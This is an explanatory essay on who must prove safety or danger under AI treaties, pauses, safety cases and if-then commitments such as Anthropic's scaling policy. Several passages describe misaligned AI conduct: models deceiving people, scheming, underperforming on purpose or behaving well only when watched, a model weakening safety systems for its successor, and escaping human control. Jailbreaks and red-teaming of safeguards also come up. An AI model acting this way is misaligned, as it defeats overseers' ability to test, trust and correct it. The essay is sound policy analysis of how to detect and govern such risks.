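# Who Bears the Burden of Proof in Conditional AI Treaties and Pauses

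## What does it mean to bear the burden of proof on AI safety?

Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed treaties and laws that would halt or limit the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Their worries include misuse, such as help with making biological weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems they have built. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely or how near such scenarios are. Any limit therefore needs a rule for cases where nobody can show whether a model is safe. A proof-of-safety rule bars development above some limit until the developer shows that the risk is acceptable. A proof-of-danger rule allows development until an evaluator or a government shows that the risk is unacceptable.

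Suppose a company trains a new model and gives it to an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. (By early 2025 the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes or something similar.) The institute runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as guide a person with little training through making a pathogen. The model gets most of the steps right but fails on the rest. The testers cannot tell whether better prompts or a more patient user would get it through, so they report no finding either way. Given these results, the company must stop if its country has signed a treaty with a proof-of-safety rule, but may carry on if the treaty has a proof-of-danger rule.

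In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that its model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of replacing the rare expertise needed for novel ones. Anthropic held that judgment "with some uncertainty".

### Burden, standard and default

The term "burden of proof" comes from the courts. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* reproduces the definition in Black's Law Dictionary, under which the burden of proof determines who loses if there is no evidence on a question or the answer is too hard to find. The term covers both the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade whoever decides.

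A dispute over a Maryland schoolboy shows how much can hang on the duty to persuade. Brian Schaffer's parents thought the public school district's education plan for him inadequate, put him in a private school and sought the cost of the tuition. As O'Connor (2005) recounts in the US Supreme Court's opinion in the case, *Schaffer v. Weast*, the administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the school district. A federal court then put the burden on the district. The same administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. (The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, as the party asking for a change.)

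The duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade need not fall on the same party. Prakken and Sartor explain in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* that a defendant who pleads self-defence in an English murder trial must produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution must then persuade the court that there was no self-defence. An AI treaty could split the duties in a similar way. The developer has the model, the training records and the logs of how its own staff use the system, and an outside inspector has none of these unless someone hands them over. That is an argument for making the developer persuade, but it also supports the weaker requirement that the developer open its files and the inspector do the persuading. The Schaffers raised much the same point about the school district's superior knowledge, and O'Connor answered that the law already gave parents access to the school's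 records and a right to an independent evaluation.

The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. In *The Thumb on the Scales of Justice*, Underwood (1977) suggests thinking of a zone in which a dispute is too close to decide. The standard sets the width of the zone, and the burden determines which side loses inside it. In most civil cases, the zone contains only ties. In criminal cases, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, it is wide enough to include cases where the evidence somewhat favours the prosecution.

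Let p be the decision-maker's probability that a model's risk is unacceptable. A proof-of-safety rule with standard s lets the model go ahead only if 1 − p exceeds s. A proof-of-danger rule with standard d stops it only if p exceeds d. If both standards are 95%, the two rules give the same result when p is below 5% or above 95%, and different results otherwise. If both are 50%, they differ only when p is exactly 50%.

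How strict a rule is therefore depends on the standard of proof as well as on who bears the burden. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being unsafe. A treaty that put the burden on inspectors but let them halt a model on a 10% suspicion would stop it, while a treaty that required the developer to show only that safety was more likely than not would let it through. Treaty bodies shouldn't be expected to have figures this precise, and Prakken and Sartor observe that reliable numbers are usually missing even in ordinary legal evidence. But the example shows that a slogan such as "developers must prove safety" is incomplete unless it specifies how strong the proof has to be.

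The last basic term is the default, meaning whether development continues or stops while nobody has proved anything either way. The education law in the Schaffer case set an explicit default, which lawyers call a "stay-put" provision. It kept the child in the current placement until the dispute was over.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

With a fixed standard, there are three states the evidence can be in.

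| State of the evidence | Proof-of-safety rule | Proof-of-danger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk shown to be acceptable | Development continues | Development continues |
| Risk shown to be unacceptable | Development stops | Development stops |
| Neither shown | Development stops | Development continues |

The rules differ only in the bottom row. That row is easily confused with one of the others, because a failure to prove one thing can sound like proof of its opposite. Prakken and Sartor explain that when a party fails to meet its burden, the decision-maker is unconvinced of the claim but need not believe it is false. For example, Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Reviewers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded in their *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*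 that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. Their conclusion does not imply that the models were dangerous.

The choice of rule would matter little if the bottom row were nearly always empty. O'Connor thought this was true of school hearings, where very few cases end in a tie. But those hearings use the ordinary civil standard, under which only a tie leaves a case undecided, and questions about frontier models are harder to settle than whether a school's plan suits a child.

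Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for handling risk as its models improve, sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in a public document that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company was already past two. Brinsa adds that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In late September, Anthropic reported in its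 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures showed no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

METR then published the results of its own investigation in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times that includes the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from the published version was open to several plausible readings, and that the company's researchers were also very uncertain. That same week, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, read the published findings as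 showing that the company had already crossed it.

If a treaty had set its limit at this threshold and required a demanding standard of proof, neither a developer trying to prove it was under the limit nor an inspector trying to prove the developer was over it would have succeeded.

A rate of progress is comparatively easy to measure, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. If that is right, most of the hardest cases will fall in the bottom row for now.

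### The choices every scheme makes

A scheme must define which models it covers before anyone has to prove anything. Most proposals use a compute threshold, so the rules apply to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. More computation tends to produce more capable models, and the specialised chips that supply it are easier to track than ideas or data. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and a former US executive order required reports from developers above 10²⁶. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues survey mostly set lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead each tie stronger controls to what a model can do. A compute threshold determines which developers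 must address whether their models are dangerous, but crossing it is not evidence of danger. Thresholds also need regular revision, since better algorithms get the same capability from less computation.

A scheme that has settled its coverage still has to say:

- what must be proved: a capability, a level of risk, or the adequacy of safeguards
- who must prove it, and to whom
- to what standard
- at what stage: training, use inside the company, or release
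- what happens in the meantime

Whether a developer can meet the burden of proof depends partly on what it has to prove. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's view, then, the evidence would have settled a question about the level of risk but not one about the threshold. Models with the same capabilities can also have different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, which Anthropic offers to everyone with extra protections and to vetted users with looser ones. A capability test gives one result for the pair, while a test of safeguards could give two.

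Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions on who should prove what. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove models dangerous, so he wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as is common in other high-risk industries. One form of such evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level in a stated setting.

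Whether a developer meets the burden of proof also depends on who reviews the evidence. METR could read material at Anthropic that the public could not, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative so that competitors would not see it. Readers of the public version get METR's conclusions but much less of the evidence behind them. If a foreign government or an international body made the decision under a treaty, developers would have strong commercial reasons to show it less, and a developer that cannot show its evidence may lose even when the evidence is good.

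A treaty would have to set both an acceptable level of risk and a standard of proof, which are easy to confuse. The level of risk is the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic, for example, has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that the true probability is no higher than the treaty allows. A strict limit on risk with a lax standard of proof can let through the same models as a looser limit that developers must prove they meet beyond reasonable doubt.

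Proof of safety that is due at release comes late if the main danger arises inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that some kinds of catastrophic harm from misalignment are more likely to come from internal use than from outside use, and the company reviews models before deploying them internally. Proof due before training would come early enough to cover every danger, but the developer would have no model to test and could offer only forecasts and results from earlier models. Compute thresholds are appealing partly because a developer can plan how much computation it will use far more reliably than it can predict what a model will be able to do.

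Testing takes time at any stage, so the drafters must also say whether development continues while testing is under way. The default during testing can differ from the default afterwards. For example, a treaty could halt development of each new model for sixty days, then let it resume unless the institute had shown that the model was dangerous.

### Starting a halt and ending one

A scheme can set one burden of proof for starting a halt and another for ending it. The requirement for loosening a limit is its relaxation condition, which some proposals develop more fully than others. Scholefield and colleagues describe a framework convention, drafted by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, that would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate means of safety and control become available. The natural party to show that they have become available is whoever wants to resume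 development. Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, would have an international network of AI safety institutes audit models above a compute threshold, with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. That wording covers how a pause begins, but not who must prove what before it ends.

The burden can also shift from one party to the other partway through. Underwood describes a kind of trigger in ordinary litigation. One party must first bring enough evidence to raise an issue, and the other party then loses unless it can persuade the judge or jury. If-then commitments, which require particular safeguards once a model reaches a particular capability, can work like this. A test result (the tripwire) is the trigger, and the developer must then show that its safeguards are good enough.

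Under a mixed arrangement in which evaluators must show danger to start a halt and the developer must show safety to end it, two companies can be treated differently even though their models have equally inconclusive test results. One company has never faced a halt and can continue. The other was halted a year ago and stays halted, although later testing has cast doubt on the original evidence without settling whether the model is dangerous. The difference in treatment comes from an earlier finding that evaluators might not make today. A drafter could defend this by arguing that a model that once looked dangerous deserves more suspicion, or could avoid it by giving every halt an expiry date, so that evaluators would have to prove danger again to renew it.

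## What must a developer show under a proof-of-safety rule?

By early 2023, outside evaluators had begun testing large language models for dangerous capabilities, and some people in the field thought a company should be free to release a model if the testers found nothing wrong. In online debates that April, critics wanted the company instead to supply evidence of safety strong enough to convince a government reviewer beyond reasonable doubt. They borrowed the idea from drug licensing and gave few details about the evidence. One suggestion was that a developer should be able to explain nearly all of a model's decision-making in terms people can understand, which no developer could do at the time.

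Later that year, ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed applying the demand only above a "danger threshold" of training compute. Developers above it would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Above a second threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, only a single multinational research body could build systems. At a minimum, Miotti wanted compelling evidence that a system would not deceive people of its own accord. Miotti's other examples of evidence, offered only as illustrations, vary widely in difficulty. A developer could estimate whether it costs more than $100,000 to jailbreak its model (to get past the safeguards with crafted prompts), but it is hard to see how it could list every fact the model has learned. Miotti concedes that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

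In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) define affirmative safety as a proactive case that a developer's activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds, which regulators would set. Their sample thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They give no time period for these figures, which matters because a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 10,000 over a decade.

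Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence from a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the company itself, including its information security and emergency plans. They suggest testing the tools a developer uses to examine a model's internal workings. Testers would assemble a hundred models, some of which ignore instructions when they infer that nobody is monitoring them. The developer would have to identify these models by examining their internal workings, using only inputs on which all hundred behave identically. If its tools failed, the developer would have little basis for using them as evidence that its own model is safe. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that, as of 2024, research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would add much to a case for safety.

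### Building a safety case

The usual way to organise this evidence is a safety case, which AI researchers borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. As described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a safety case has the same default as a proof-of-safety rule.

Google DeepMind published a case of this kind in 2025, arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of the case by six outsiders. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the case and for being unusually explicit about its reasoning, but found problems at almost every step.

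The developer first specifies which system the safety case covers, with which tools and safeguards, who will use it, and for how long. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with an online account can use. It allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and the developer must write a new case once the model's gains reach that limit. Google DeepMind limited its case to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

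The developer must next identify the hazards, or potential sources of harm. Engineers in other industries list these early, so that they can design some of them out and reduce the rest. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI developers tend to argue for safety only when a model is ready for release, on the grounds that they can't find anything wrong with it. Aerospace engineers rely on decisions they made throughout development, and a test flight that doesn't crash is only a small part of their argument. Google DeepMind published no full hazard analysis with its case, so the reviewers did their own. In one of their scenarios, a model weakens the company's safety systems and its successor exploits the weakness. A safety case about either model alone could miss this hazard.

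The developer also needs a risk threshold. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a less than one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. Other industries often set two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, and if the risk is below the lower one, the developer doesn't have to reduce it further. In between, the developer must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and can stop only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Google DeepMind's case left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

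The claims connect the threshold to the evidence, and together they must imply that the system meets it. Google DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then claimed that Gemini lacked at least one of the two. The reviewers attacked the first claim with two accidents. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Neither required any stealth. (Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion line, but the CrowdStrike outage, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, clears it.)

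The evidence can include test results, expert judgement, mathematical models and records of how the company works. A reviewer has to judge how strongly each piece supports the claim it is meant to support. In this case, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on the stealth tasks the company had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusion about situational awareness.

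The review took about four person-months for a single round of comments, a long time for a company under commercial pressure to release its next model. After the review, a board or a regulator makes the decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that these decision-makers will increasingly receive coherent-looking documents, partly written by AI, that they do not understand. The researchers propose that whoever signs off should have to show they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them.

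### When the model lacks the capability

The simplest safety case is an argument that a model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through such an argument for cyberattacks. In their example scenario, a person with no technical expertise uses the model to perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They recommend testing the easiest scenarios first, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that the same attacks are easy for models and for people.

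Testers then need tasks they can safely run. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Ideally, the testers first give the exercises to unaided non-experts and apprentices to learn what scores to expect. Then they test the model, giving it software tools, extra training and many rounds of prompting to bring out its full ability. The developer wants the model to score below the apprentices, but even if it does, the developer must still defend every step in the argument from that result to the real world.

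| What the developer must defend | What could undermine it |
|---|---|
| The scenarios include the attacks that matter | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The exercises predict real hacking ability | Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on |
| The pass mark reflects an apprentice's real skill | Volunteers in a study may try less hard than real attackers |
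| The testers brought out the model's full ability | A state may have better training data, or the model may underperform on purpose |
| The company can handle new kinds of attack | Harm may outpace monitoring, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public |

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions should attach probabilities. If the argument needs all five claims in the table, and the claims are independent, a developer that is 90% sure of each should be only about 59% sure of the conclusion.

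### When the capability is present

If the next version of the model passes the apprentice mark, the developer can no longer rely on the model's inability to cause harm and must show that its safeguards stop people from exploiting what the model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the same switch from an inability case to one based on mitigations. Anthropic's latest models have already reached this point for known chemical and biological weapons.

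*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how the new argument might work for novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer pays a red team, testers who play the attackers, to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long they take. It then feeds these times into a model of the risk.

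Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the expected damage from a success, p(t) the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. The yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded model and for a world without it. The difference is the risk the model adds, which must stay below the threshold.

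The safeguards matter because they slow attackers down. Suppose a plot needs 100 answers from the model, and a novice makes five requests a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If getting 100 requests past the safeguards adds another 60 days, the novice doesn't reach the same chance of success until day 80, and anyone who gives up earlier never reaches it.

A safety case of this kind can fail after release even if the model stays the same, because users keep finding and sharing new jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working throughout deployment, and require the developer to fix any problem within a month. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the threshold, so a fix within a month was fast enough. But the simulation's parameters were only examples, and the argument depends on attacks taking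 weeks or months. The paper leaves open what to do about harms that an attacker could cause in days or with a handful of requests.

The safeguards also protect only the copies of the model that the company controls, since a thief with the model's weights could run it without the company's filters. The example case offers little more on this risk than a statement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A regulator following Wasil and colleagues would want evidence about the company's information security.

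If the model may be misaligned, the developer could argue that it reliably won't use its dangerous capabilities, or that other AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues found in 2024 that neither argument had well-established methods to support it, partly because a model might behave well just to pass the tests.

### How strong could the demand be?

Under the weakest version of the rule, a developer need only test a model and find nothing wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it over several months. Passing such tests doesn't rule out failures that the testers missed.

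A stricter rule would require a numerical bound on the risk, such as Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million. A numerical bound makes systems comparable and gives developers a target, but showing that a risk is that small by testing alone would take an enormous amount of testing. Goemans and colleagues, who include Buhl, chose a qualitative threshold for their cyber template because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Clymer and colleagues do calculate a number, but they call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. For now, a regulator would learn more from the assumptions behind such a figure than from the figure itself.

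Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to go further and provide a "quantitative safety guarantee", the strictest form of which is a mathematical proof. The guarantee has three components. A safety specification formally defines which effects are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier checks that the AI satisfies the specification in the world the model describes, and issues a certificate that others can audit. For an AI that designs molecules for medical research, the specification might limit how harmful a molecule can be, and the world model would predict each molecule's effects on the body.

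A successful proof would cover every situation the world model includes, far more than any tester could try. Nobody would need to understand the AI's inner workings, because the verifier can check its outputs instead. That partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who doubt that formal methods can cope with large general-purpose networks. But the proof would not cover differences between the world model and the real world. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

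People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest specifying a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. The range has to be wide enough to include what people actually do, but a very wide range may include someone who can use almost any useful output to cause harm.

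Errors in the world model also add up. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system it certifies as safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

The specification can fail too, since "harm" has no agreed formal definition. A proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need such a definition and a way to predict what people do with the advice.

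Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit, which seems right. They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. An attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to show that everything the system might do is acceptable. The model that lets an AI plan may also not be one that people can check. Better automated theorem proving would make verification easier, but developers would still have to justify the world model and the specification by other means.

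### Is the rule a ban in disguise?

Critics in the 2023 debates objected that nobody knows how to prove a model safe, so a rule that demands proof would ban AI development. They added that if regulators enforced it loosely, it might have little to do with safety. Companies might file six thousand pages of paperwork that only large firms could afford to produce, or prove something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur.

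One reply is that developers should have to provide evidence rather than proof. Buhl and colleagues note that even in established safety cases, developers rarely demonstrate a claim with certainty. Requiring only evidence answers the charge that the rule amounts to a ban, but it strengthens the second complaint, because a lenient reviewer might accept "we spent a lot on testing and found nothing". Feakins and colleagues describe a similar problem in other industries, where safety documents merely confirm what a company has already decided. They call this "paper safety". To avoid it, a rule would have to set a clear standard of proof and give reviewers enough time and access to reject a weak case.

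Another reply is to apply the rule only above a threshold, as Miotti, Wasil and Dalrymple would all do in some form. That would exempt most AI work, but not the developers the objection is mainly about. Miotti put the upper threshold at about the size of the original ChatGPT, which today's frontier models far exceed.

Some supporters accept that the rule would amount to a ban, and they see developers' inability to meet its demand for proof as a reason to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that humanity should not build systems that could cause extinction without "justified confidence in a positive outcome". Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that if nobody can write an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, nobody should deploy it. Under Miotti's proposal, the multinational body would continue the research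 needed to develop such systems safely. A treaty without such a provision could also halt the work that might eventually let developers meet the demand.

How close the rule comes to a ban depends on the risk and the standard of proof. A developer whose model fails even easy hacking exercises could plausibly meet a moderate standard on cyberattacks. But no method described here could show that a highly capable model has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping human control, so for a developer held to that standard the rule would amount to a ban, as the critics say.

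## How do if-then commitments turn a test result into a halt?

An if-then commitment leaves developers alone until a model reaches the tripwire, and then requires a pause only if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on early versions of the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

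### From tripwire to pause

Karnofsky's main example is an AI that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. An AI adviser would offer that expertise to anyone who wanted to make one. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines this person as having a college education, no deep experience in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

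In the ideal test, researchers would give such people basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes cheaper and less realistic substitutes. Participants could attempt equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. Researchers could also have a human expert stand in for the AI over chat, learn where novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into automated questions for models. The cheapest tests, which were also the most common in 2024, just ask the model about biology and chemistry.

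Failing an easy test can be reassuring evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but a model that answers every textbook question may still guide someone poorly through the real work. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the tripwire capability, but testers would have no practical way to find out. Karnofsky writes that developers should arguably then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

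A commitment can also include a buffer, so that safeguards are required when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines computation with better algorithms. Anthropic (2026) admits on the policy's web page that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. The company dropped the figure in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

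The "then" part of Karnofsky's example has two requirements. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and must store the model's weights securely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A red team can check the first requirement by trying to break the safeguards. The second is harder to check because one weakness can undo many good security practices.

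A developer that can't meet both requirements must not deploy the model or even store it. An unprepared developer would be in breach as soon as it finished a model with the capability, so Karnofsky expects that it would have to pause at the first warning signs. But a test result never causes a halt on its own, because a developer with good enough safeguards can continue past the tripwire.

### The case for waiting, and its limits

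Karnofsky's main argument is that people who disagree about when the weapons capability will arrive can accept the same commitment. Someone who thinks it is imminent expects to need strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects to need little more than testing. The commitment also gives companies a deadline, since a company that expects to reach the tripwire in two years knows how long it has to improve its security.

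This compromise is easiest to maintain while models fail the easy tests. Once models pass them, the disagreement about timing becomes one about the burden of proof. The first person wants safeguards because nobody can show that the model is harmless, while the second may feel they never agreed to expensive measures just because a model passed a simple biology test.

Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a tripwire capability. Testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do, and later improvements may add new capabilities. Karnofsky also doubts that if-then commitments can be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. The commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents, and today's tripwires could prove wrong.

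Karnofsky also doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. In the long run, the framework would need regulation and probably international coordination, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty tries to provide. Until then, a company that keeps its promises could lose ground to one that makes none. Early commitments can therefore include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a noncompliant rival is close to building more capable models. This protects careful companies, but one careless company near the frontier could release all the others from their promises.

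### Pausing together

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, try to solve the same problem by having the rivals pause too. Under their proposal, a company pauses certain research and development activities if its new model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, meaning it shows the capabilities the testers were looking for. Other developers are told of the discovery and pause related work. Researchers then analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place, and the companies resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. The process repeats each time a model fails.

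The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in who runs it. In the first and loosest, companies pause voluntarily, and only public pressure holds them to it. In the second, companies agree among themselves on the conditions for a pause. In the third, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and the companies all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run the evaluations and pause if they find dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett treat antitrust law as a major obstacle because it may prohibit competitors from agreeing to stop work.

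A coordinated pause starts under something like a proof-of-danger rule and ends under something closer to a proof-of-safety rule. To trigger the pause, testers need to show only that a model failed agreed tests, which is much easier than showing that it would cause a catastrophe. However, a company may have to stop even if nobody has found anything wrong with its own models, so every participant has a reason to argue for tests that models rarely fail.

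In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues propose if-then commitments as an interim measure until regulation is in place. They want major companies to specify promptly which safety measures they will take if their systems show particular "red-line" capabilities, with independent scrutiny of the commitments. They also argue that, because tests can easily miss problems, developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, rather than regulators presuming that frontier systems are safe until someone proves otherwise. The two proposals are compatible if the burden shifts to the developer at the red line.

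### Two ways to word a trigger

The burden can also shift earlier, in the wording of the trigger. One commitment might require safeguards if "the model has this capability", and another if "we cannot rule out that the model has this capability". If the tests are inconclusive, the developer can continue as before under the first wording but must add the safeguards under the second.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses the second approach. It groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The baseline, ASL-2, applies to a model only if Anthropic can show it is sufficiently far below certain capability thresholds. If Anthropic can't show this, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and move to ASL-3. One of the thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological,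 radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the company's previous best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. These findings did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was still investigating. But the company could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, which it had been able to do for Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller advance released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2.

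The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks (ways to reliably get past all the safeguards) and planned to fix any they found within days or weeks. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a large file, this limit gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

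If the trigger had required proof of the capability, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under ASL-2 while its investigation continued. The wording therefore affected the safeguards, but it had much less effect on the release, because Anthropic had started preparing ASL-3 after launching Sonnet 3.7, when it expected that a later model might need it. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

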